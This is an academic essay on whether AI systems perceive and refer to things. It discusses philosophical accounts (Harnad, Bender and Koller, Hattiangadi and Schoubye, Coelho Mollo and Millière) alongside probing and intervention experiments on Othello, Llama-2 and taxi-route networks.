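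Before retraining any models, Ahmed and colleagues had also measured how much a picture improves the accuracy of answers. Across ten fields, including X-rays, documents and video frames, the gain ran from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Where the picture adds 77 points, models can't be getting most of the answers from the questions alone. So vision-language models do use images, despite what the missing-image experiments might suggest. They rely on them heavily for some questions and hardly at all for others, and their answers often sound the same in both cases.

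### Robots that reach for cups

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red cup", and produces movements for a robot. If the cup always stood to the left of a plate in training, a robot that picks it up a hundred times may be responding to the cup, or it may have learned to reach to the left of plates. We can't determine which from a high success rate on a familiar table.

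An experimenter can test whether a robot arm is tracking the cup or following a regularity in the images by moving the cup to the other side of the plate. If the arm still closes on the empty place, it was following the regularity. She can also change the tablecloth or the lighting and leave the cup where it is, which should make no difference to a robot that tracks the cup. Or she can cover the camera and see whether the arm still reaches. None of the missing-image experiments described above had a model control a robot, so their percentages don't measure how often an arm would keep reaching without images.

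A robot looking at a cup has two advantages over a model that answers questions about an uploaded photograph of one. Its camera shows the cup as it is now, whereas the photograph may be out of date. The robot can also move, so if it predicts a handle on the far side, it can go round and test the prediction. This resembles Husserl's description of seeing an object from one side, although the robot could predict a handle without anything appearing to it.

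Harnad doubts that we can divide such a robot neatly into sensors on the outside and a computer in the middle. He thinks most of what happens throughout the brain is sensing and moving. He accepts that we will need experiments to find out whether a computer with sensors and limbs attached could do everything a person can.

### Which conditions do current systems meet?

Here is how current systems fare on the conditions that the accounts of perception set.

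| What it takes to perceive a wall | Do current systems do it? |
|---|---|
| A sensory state with more detail about the wall than the system uses (Dretske) | Yes, since any digital photograph supplies it |
| The ability to turn some of that detail into knowledge or belief (Dretske) | Disputed, because it depends on what counts as a belief |
| Representing the wall's size, shape or colour as the same while the image changes (Burge) | Unevenly in tests of vision-language models, and often without a check for answers that the question gives away |
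| The wall causes the state that represents it (part of Searle's account) | Only when the image affects the answer, which varies greatly by subject |
| Expectations about the hidden side that moving can fulfil or disappoint (part of Husserl's account) | Not from a single photograph, though experimenters can test for such predictions in a robot |
| Conscious experience of the wall (Searle, Husserl, naive realists) | Nobody can test this from outside |

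The late-2025 models most clearly failed the causal condition. When they described a picture nobody had supplied, nothing in front of a camera caused the description. That doesn't show they fail to perceive when they have a picture, just as a person who sometimes hallucinates can still see. But a person's hallucinations are usually rare, while these models described missing pictures more often than not.

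Better experiments could settle most of the other rows, but not the last. Harnad imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person for a lifetime. He says building it would fully explain how we do what we do, but that we still couldn't observe whether it felt anything. Lerchner argues that no calculation could produce experience, so he thinks such a test is unnecessary.

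## Can a system trained on text refer to things?

Reference is the link between a word or internal state and the particular thing or kind it picks out. When a robot reaches for a cup, its camera receives light from that cup. A basic language model has only ever received text, yet it answers questions about cups, Paris and uranium. The words a model produces could refer to things, as the word "kitchen" does on an architect's plan, even if its internal states did not, so we need to ask about the words and the states separately.

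### The octopus and the ant

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case against reference in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the islanders write about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Bender and Koller expected it to get by until someone asked for help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult, and then to fail because it has no idea what a coconut is.

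Contrary to that prediction, language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out. They retell the story so that the islanders never notice the change. Their version relies on the intuition that the messages mean nothing to the octopus, however good they are, and no longer requires the octopus to make a mistake.

The story shows that fluent replies are weak evidence of a connection with coconuts. It also shows that patterns among signals don't determine what the signals are about, since people talking about something else could have produced the same patterns. But the octopus learned its signals from people who really were talking about coconuts, and the story gives no reason to ignore this.

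Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anything. Putnam thought that the line doesn't depict Churchill, and that the ant wouldn't have referred to him even if its track had spelled out his name. So a mark's shape is not enough to make it about something, whether the mark is a picture or a word.

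In Putnam's example, an ant crawling on sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has no connection with Churchill and would have walked the same way if he had never been born. A language model's use of "Churchill" does depend on him, because the model learned the name from books and articles that people wouldn't have written without him. Putnam's example therefore can't show by itself that a model's words fail to refer.

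### Borrowing a name

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. For a name, the relevant fact is usually a chain of use. People who knew the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano called him by that name, others learned it from them, and later speakers who never met him refer to him because their use descends from those earlier uses.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) retells one of their examples, in which a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats this to her teacher. The proof was Kurt Gödel's, so the only thing Lucy believes about Peano is false. Even so, she has said something false about Peano, not something true about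 Gödel.

If Lucy can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, a model's ignorance of him doesn't prevent it from referring to him either. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model learns from words that people have already used to refer to things, not from bare shapes. If the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him too. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) reports that Koch defended a similar view in 2025 for proper names and some other terms.

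This answers the octopus story if the octopus counts as using the islanders' words. But a telegraph cable also passes on the word "coconut", and a parrot can learn to say "Napoleon" from its owner. Both words have the right history, yet we wouldn't say that the cable or the parrot refers to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore need to explain how using a word differs from transmitting it.

Cappelen and Dever make a more general proposal. They want to remove human features, such as intentions, from theories of reference and keep the underlying relation. The theories mention these features because philosophers designed them for people. Many philosophers suppose that we keep a "mental file" on each person we know of. Lucy's file on Peano might contain mistakes, but it is still about him if most of its information comes from him, even through many other people. On this view, a machine can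 denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training, and we don't have to decide first whether the machine intends anything. Their credit score example relies on the same idea.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both proposals. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if a speaker's intentions give them one, and that language models have no such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing.

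For the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still call her statement false, because she was talking about the animal. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when all her listeners reasonably interpret her differently.

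Other words depend on intentions in less obvious ways. Suppose Sita says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall, is quite tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds but false if she is comparing him with people in general. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the average for boys of his age as 102–109 cm and credit the figure to ChatGPT.) Even a word with a settled meaning has that meaning only within one of many possible languages, and the speaker's intention helps determine which language's conventions apply. "Boot" can mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, but in Canada it means footwear. Intention isn't enough by itself, since Sita can't expect Canadians in Toronto to understand the British use.

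Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about any of this. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. When a thought containing the first concept leads her to speak, that connection is her intention, and she doesn't need to be able to describe it.

They deny that models have anything similar, for several reasons. Software splits text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning. The same numbers encode "bat" whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. Developers train models to predict tokens, so any beliefs a model has would be about which tokens go together.

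### Does Lucy need an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen partly about how people inherit names. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of chains of use, said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, because few people could put it into words, and they know of no clear argument that a model couldn't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to talk like everyone else wouldn't determine which kind of bat a speaker means. They also argue that models lack even slight intentions.

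The aardvark case shows that a new intention can break the chain, but not that a speaker needs an intention to continue it. Lucy seems to do nothing beyond picking up the name and using it. The parrot case suggests that continuing the chain takes more than the absence of a new intention, but the extra requirement could be an ability to use the name appropriately in new sentences.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe a case that helps their opponents. Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the original speaker's intention determines what she reports, although she couldn't say what it was. They think such cases are rare among people. Such cases could be normal for a system that learned all its words from others.

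Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim about the encoding of "bat" is true only at the start. The model begins with the same list of numbers each time a given token appears, but its layers then change that list in response to the surrounding words. Rhee makes this point about "Paris", which a model handles differently in a sentence about the Louvre and in one about Paris, Texas. If a model has one internal state for the animal and another for the equipment, and these states explain what it writes, it has much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has such states, because this can't be determined from how software splits up text.

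The training objective doesn't settle the question either, because a process can select for one thing and produce states that are about something else. Natural selection favoured human brains because they helped people to survive and reproduce, but people think about the weather and prime numbers.

A harder problem is that there may be nothing inside a model that shows which language it has learned. Suppose a community spoke a language with the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that training on that community's writing would plausibly give a model exactly the same weights as training on English.

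They use this case against a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* has meaning, although the machine has no intentions, because the process preserves what she wrote. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that training makes models preserve intelligibility in a similar way. But if the weights would be the same whatever the words meant, models seem sensitive only to patterns that usually accompany meaning. The case doesn't refute Mandelkern and Linzen, who, as externalists, would expect two identical models to refer to different things if they had learned their words from different communities.

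Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a separate objection. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a famous boxer may be the main source of what a model has read under that name. On Cappelen and Dever's view, they argue, the model would then refer to the boxer even when it was telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could reasonably reply that the relevant source in that case is the customer's own record, which the model has just received. But their principle mentions only information from training, so they would have to extend it. They would also have to explain what serves as a mental file in a network, since, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, not every effect represents its dominant cause.

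If a model's outputs mean nothing, we need to explain how people learn from them. Suppose someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the reader pretends a competent speaker wrote the sentence and chooses the reading that makes it relevant and informative. They call the result "ersatz meaning". This explains how they can use ChatGPT's figure themselves without being inconsistent. The account is still awkward for such a plain sentence, and the reasons for accepting it depend on the claims about models' internal states that experiments may overturn.

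### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate Harnad's symbol grounding problem for language models, whose internal states are vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than symbols. The vector grounding problem is how these vectors could be about anything in the world without depending on an interpreter.

Researchers use "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The word "dog" illustrates them:

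| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to | Does this explain the link to dogs? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | Yes, because this is the link in question |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements | Only if these are already about dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | Only if some of those words already refer |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" | Only if that speaker's word already refers |
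| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge | Only if the entries are already about dogs |

Referential grounding is central because the other four kinds connect representations with one another without explaining how any of them refers to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them on this point but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor, so they have to address why a picture of a dog stored in a machine would be about dogs any more than the word is. Rhee notes that the published version of their paper also allows "sensorimotor grounding" to mean direct contact between sensors and the world. They deny that reference requires such contact.

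Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend relational grounding by arguing that a word's meaning can come from its role among other words. This is most plausible for "and", which people use by moving from two statements to their combination and back. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, so "and" joins statements only if the words on either side of it already state something.

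In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, drawn from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Models trained on text can easily meet the first condition. People write about dogs partly because of what dogs do, so their text carries information about dogs, and a network trained on that text can too.

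### How human feedback could fix a function

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns the further training that developers give to chatbots. In one common form, people compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. The developers then adjust the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. One method, called direct preference optimisation, increases the quantity

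log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋),

where p₊ and p₋ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities before this training.

Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and starts with a probability of 0.4 for "Canberra" and 0.5 for "Sydney". The quantity is zero at this point. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.2, it rises to about 1.48, using natural logarithms. The change in weights strengthens whichever internal states helped to produce "Canberra". Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if a state helped because it carried information about Australia's capital, training has given it the function of carrying that information. The model can then misrepresent the capital when the state fails to carry it. Occasional false answers are therefore compatible with reference, as long as the state has that function.

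But the formula contains only the judges' choice, not the facts about Australia. If the judges all believed that Sydney was the capital, the same procedure would reinforce "Sydney". Perhaps the states' function is to track what judges believe, or what they like to read. This is the problem of the frog's detector again, with the judges' opinion in place of the small dark thing.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply as Neander did about light on the retina. The judges prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the system tracks the fact by tracking their opinion. This reply works when judges know the subject and are asked to reward accuracy. It works less well when they prefer a confident or flattering answer to a true one, because then the facts don't explain which states survived.

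Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious claim about prediction alone. People can express the same fact in thousands of sentences, so a network may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the fact than by memorising the sentences. There is some evidence for this from networks trained on records of board games, which can develop states that track the position on the board. But games have fixed rules and few pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to hold only in limited areas of ordinary language.

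### Controllers and profiles

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of whether models could do just as well without referential grounding. The question matters for teleosemantic theories, on which a state has the function of carrying information about dogs only if carrying that information helps explain why training preserved the state. If patterns among words explained the model's success equally well, the explanation would not need to mention dogs.

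Wojciech Kryszak raises another objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post introducing their published paper. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady temperature, until they guide the machine's behaviour successfully. Kryszak asks how a model's internal states differ from those of such controllers. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that a controller's state has very simple content, or can add a requirement like Shea's, that the system achieve its results across a range of inputs and conditions. Either answer makes reference a modest achievement. Coelho Mollo and Millière are content with that, since they don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything or has a mind.

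Rhee thinks they have made reference too simple in a different respect. He argues that people have a referential profile, rather than the single link between "Paris" and the city that talk of a word "hooking onto" an object suggests. Someone who refers to Paris can tell it apart from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, accept a correction if she puts it in Germany, and keep to the subject as a conversation develops. One speaker may remember a childhood trip and another only a map, but they can discuss the same city because their profiles overlap enough and each can correct the other. We use abilities like these to judge whether other people refer to Paris, since we can't inspect their mental images.

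According to Rhee, human writing contains traces of these profiles, and training turns the traces into numerical relations a model can use. The model gets a limited kind of reference from human practice without sharing human perception or memory. He also thinks the vector grounding account needs to explain how a network stores a profile and selects the part relevant in context.

This addition is useful because a model that couldn't distinguish the two cities called Paris would have a poor claim to refer to either. But a profile made entirely of relations among words could fit some other set of objects with the same structure, which is Newman's objection again. Rhee relies on the history of human use to connect the profile with the real Paris. That history still determines which city the word refers to, and the profile helps explain what a competent user of the word can do.

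Reference can be inherited without depending on an interpreter, although Rhee's term for a model's reference, "derivative", can suggest otherwise. Lucy got the name "Peano" from other people, but her thought about him doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of her. A model's internal states could likewise get their reference from human writing and keep it when no one is reading the output. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't establish this, because it concerns words rather than internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument would establish it if training gives the states the right function.

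They add that these contents may not match human concepts. A network may track some feature that helps it predict text or earn approval but that humans have no word for. Its output could then include our word "dog" while the state behind it is about a slightly different category.

### Does thought need the senses?

All these arguments allow that a person can refer to things by relying on other people. The disagreement with Harnad is over whether reference can depend on other people entirely. His learner could pick up "zebra" from a description because she had already seen horses and stripes. A model trained only on text has no words that it has connected to things through perception. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that its complete dependence on human intermediaries makes it substantially different from the biological case.

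In his 2023 address *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers argued that it doesn't, and that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without ever having had any senses. Mathematics is the most plausible example of something it could think about, since it isn't obvious that a mind would need eyes or hands to work out that seven is prime. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it doesn't think.

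The possibility of a pure thinker doesn't show that any language model is one. Thinking about Paris, unlike thinking about the number seven, requires a connection with a particular city, which externalists say text can supply. It is more doubtful that text can supply everything in a sighted person's thought about red, since part of what she knows is how red looks. A system might therefore refer to red things and reason correctly about them while lacking one human way of thinking about the colour.

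### Text alone is a limiting case

Many current models receive more than text, but adding images doesn't guarantee that a model uses them, as the research on missing pictures showed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in pixels may learn only patterns among pixels. Attaching a finished language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's words are about if a separate controller handles all the movement.

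They regard training that connects perception with action as more promising. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series models learn from images, language, records of movement and sensor readings of the robot's own position. Some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. The training of these states can therefore depend on the results of the robot's actions as well as on judges' opinions. Something similar happens when developers train a model to write programs and a computer tests whether each program works.

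Tools also change a model's connection to the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a request for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita recommends the F train because she remembers the route, whereas a language model, they say, has no memories of either place to consult. But a model that can query a transport service can consult that. The reply reaches the model as text, as Searle would point out, but its content depends on whether the F train is running today.

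It is then less clear which system does the referring. The model may find that the line is closed, save a note in an external file, and use it an hour later to plan another journey. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such cases belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole arrangement over time, but leave the question open.

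## What do experiments on the internal states of models show?

A language model may have one internal state for the animal called a bat and another for a cricket bat. Researchers can look for such states because they can record every number inside a network while it processes a sentence, change some of the numbers and run the network again. People use the results to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

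The weakest claim about an internal state is that someone can read information about the world from it. Tree rings meet this standard, although nothing in the tree uses them to work out its age. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information to produce its output. The strongest is that the state is about the world, so that it can be right or wrong about bats, for example. Showing that the network uses the state doesn't establish this, because a system can use a state that carries information about several things at once, as the frog does with its detector.

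### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

Suppose a network's state after reading a city's name has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂ (real models have thousands). They are 4 and 1 for Oslo, at latitude 60° north, and 1 and 1 for Cairo, at 30°. The probe 10x₁ + 20x₂ gives the right latitude for both. If the numbers for Rome are 2.2 and 1, the probe gives 42°, which is also right. Researchers test probes on examples that, like Rome here, they didn't use to choose the weights.

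A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the network's internal states. The researcher supplied the latitudes and chose the probe's weights, and the probe is not part of the network. The network itself may never combine the two numbers in this way.

To find out whether the network uses them, the researcher has to intervene. She can add a chosen list of numbers d to the state x, scaled by some amount α:

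x′ = x + αd.

In the example, she could raise Rome's first number from 2.2 to 4, so that the probe reads 60°. If the model then describes Rome's winters as long and dark, its later layers depend on the number she changed. If its description doesn't change, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use. The change in output also has to fit the new latitude, because a large enough disturbance will change any network's output.

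### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so its legality depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board.

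In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, in the order of play. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The researchers gave the network no rules and no picture of a board. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

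The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's state whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while slightly more complex probes were wrong on 1.7%. Similar probes on an untrained network with random weights were wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Probes can therefore do much better than guessing even when the network has learned nothing, because its state still contains traces of the moves.

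The researchers then picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's state until the probe classified the disc as black. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting as errors both the legal moves it left out and the illegal ones it included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another thousand cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is particularly hard to explain as copying, since no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

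In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why the linear probes had failed. They kept the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. The colours had been hard to read because the colour belonging to the player about to move changes every turn. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

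This also made the editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn over a disc on the internal board with an average of 0.10 errors, or remove one with an average of 0.02, by adding a single direction to the state at each layer. But the internal board didn't explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also has simpler ways of finding legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the moves in late positions, so the network seems to use more than one method there.

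### Larger models and shared geometry

These results from 2022 and 2023 concern one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. When trained on all the computer-generated games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

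The two researchers looked for a mapping that would turn one model's internal states into another's, and measured how closely the states matched afterwards. They didn't edit any internal boards. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. They conclude that the models have learned the same features of the board, and regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

A problem with this argument is that two systems can share an internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property. Suppose one network arranges cities by latitude and another by average temperature. Most cities would fall in roughly the same order, so a mapping between the two arrangements would fit well. The networks would differ only on unusual cities such as Quito, which is almost on the equator but cool because of its altitude. Similarly, seven models trained on the same lists of moves could agree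 because they all track the board, or because they all track some simpler pattern in the moves.

For their comparison, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between Bart and Mistral on the computer-generated games, but with that amount of training, both models still predicted an illegal move about a third of the time. Whatever they shared, it wasn't an accurate representation of the board that reliably guided their moves. The earlier edits to a single small network are better evidence that a model uses a representation of the board.

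### A board, or the moves that led to it?

One could object that the small network's states are about lists of moves, since it never received anything else. Othello makes this hard to settle because the rules and the list of moves together determine the whole board, so every fact about the board is also a complicated fact about the list. A program also generated the games, so there were no physical discs.

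Two different orders of play can produce the same position. A network that tracks the board rather than the list of moves should allow the same continuations after both. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the two networks that Li's group had built, one trained on the random games and the other on about 140,000 games from real tournaments. They scored each network from 0 to 1 on whether it treated different routes to the same position alike. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the tournament network 0.00.

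The tournament network did reasonably well on the older measures. Probes could read over 90% of the board's squares from its internal states, and about 95% of its top predictions were legal. But when Vafa and colleagues gave each of its moves a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, it completed only 66% of games legally. At that rate, about 55% of sixty-move games contain no replacement (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55), so the network must have failed in roughly three-quarters of the games with at least one. The other network completed at least 96% of games even when half the moves were replaced. The tournament network probably did worse because tournament players avoid most legal moves, so much of the board's logic doesn't appear in their games.

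In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn new tasks. For each task, they gave every position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks briefly on a few examples, and checked how they labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same position, and often give different labels to different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer (the design that most language models use) scored 0.703 for treating the same position alike and 0.624 for separating different ones. The same design without prior training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843.

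Learning to predict Othello moves had not made this network any more likely to use the board for other tasks. The researchers found that networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal. When they trained a network of another design to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently exactly the same as those on the real one.

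This is compatible with the successful edits, because Li's group changed states in a network doing the task it was trained for, whereas the later test examined how other networks handled a new task. But it narrows what we can say about content. If training preserved a state because it helped to predict legal moves, a teleosemantic theory could take it to represent who owns each disc, or just whatever about the position affects the next move. For the network trained on random games, the edits to single discs and the equal treatment of different routes favour the view that its states represent discs on an abstract board. For the others, the less specific content fits the evidence better.

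### Places and dates in Llama-2

Language models learn from text about real places, so researchers can look inside them for a map of the actual world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and works of art. They trained linear probes to predict each one's coordinates or date from the model's internal state.

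They measured success with R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of guessing the average).

A score of 0 is no better than the average and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the results on new examples were:

| What the probe had to read | R² |
|---|---|
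| Places around the world | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Dates of death of historical figures | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 |

More complex probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so the information is available in a simple form. If any rule for matching states to places is allowed, finding a match proves nothing, as Newman's objection shows. Here the rule had to be linear and had to work for places that weren't used to choose it, which rules out almost all arbitrary rules.

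Gurnee and Tegmark also considered that the model's states might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn during its own training that anything in Norway is far to the north, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To check this, they trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself arranges places in space, and said it didn't fully rule out an arrangement built from overlapping regions.

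They also made clear that a model doesn't necessarily use a coordinate that a probe can read from its internal states. To look for evidence that it does, they searched for individual units whose weights were similar to the probe's, and found some that responded to location or date across different kinds of names. They then changed the activity of such units, including one that tracked the release dates of books, songs and films, and concluded that the model does use these features. But they only conjectured that the features belong to a larger model of the world that the network uses to make predictions.

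*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses 29,503 of the works and 17,381 of the American places from this data, with the smallest Llama-2 model. Its probe looks for curves and surfaces instead of single straight directions, so it can describe a timeline that bends through the network's states. This describes more accurately how the information is laid out, but neither kind of probe can show by itself that the model uses that information.

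### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Being able to read a position from a network's internal states doesn't guarantee that the network has a coherent map either. In the main experiment of their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The street plan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of road. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes varied to imitate the effects of traffic, and a third from random routes.

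All three networks gave legal directions between 96% and 99% of the time for journeys they hadn't seen. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from each network's state with high accuracy.

The researchers argued that such tests are too easy, and illustrated this with a version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Tests would reveal this lack of information only over long sequences of moves.

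They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same sequences of turns are possible after both. The compression score measures how often a network's predictions reflect this. Two distinction scores measure how well the network separates situations that allow different turns. Precision is the share of the differences it predicts that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it predicts.

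| Routes used in training | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied as with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Next, the researchers drew the street plan that each network's directions implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The plans still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other roads. Occasional slips can't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting plan looked much more like Manhattan.

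The errors in the networks' implied maps mattered in practice when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with other legal turns, the network trained on shortest routes reached its destination in only 69% of journeys, and when they replaced 10%, it did so in only 8%. The network trained on random routes still succeeded in 97% of journeys when half its turns were replaced. It scored best of the networks tested, although its implied map was incoherent too. So networks can have better or worse internal maps, and a network whose map is seriously wrong in places can still handle many detours.

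The probe could read the right intersection from the first network more than 90% of the time, but that network couldn't recover from a wrong turn. It is safer to say that the network carried information about the taxi's location but used it poorly. From the probe alone, we might have concluded that the network knew where the taxi was.

The same paper applied a version of the compression test to language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when the researchers gave it two sets of clues that left the same possibilities open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and scored 0.21. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems, but the test could be repeated on them.

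### Good orbits and the wrong force

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation. The force between a planet and the sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn Newton's laws. They used those laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

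They then trained the network a little further to give the force on each planet, using the correct forces as examples. This should have been easy if the network had already organised its predictions around masses, distances and velocities, but its answers were poor. The researchers used software that searches for formulas to fit a law to the network's answers for each of five random samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all wrong. In one sample, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The software recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

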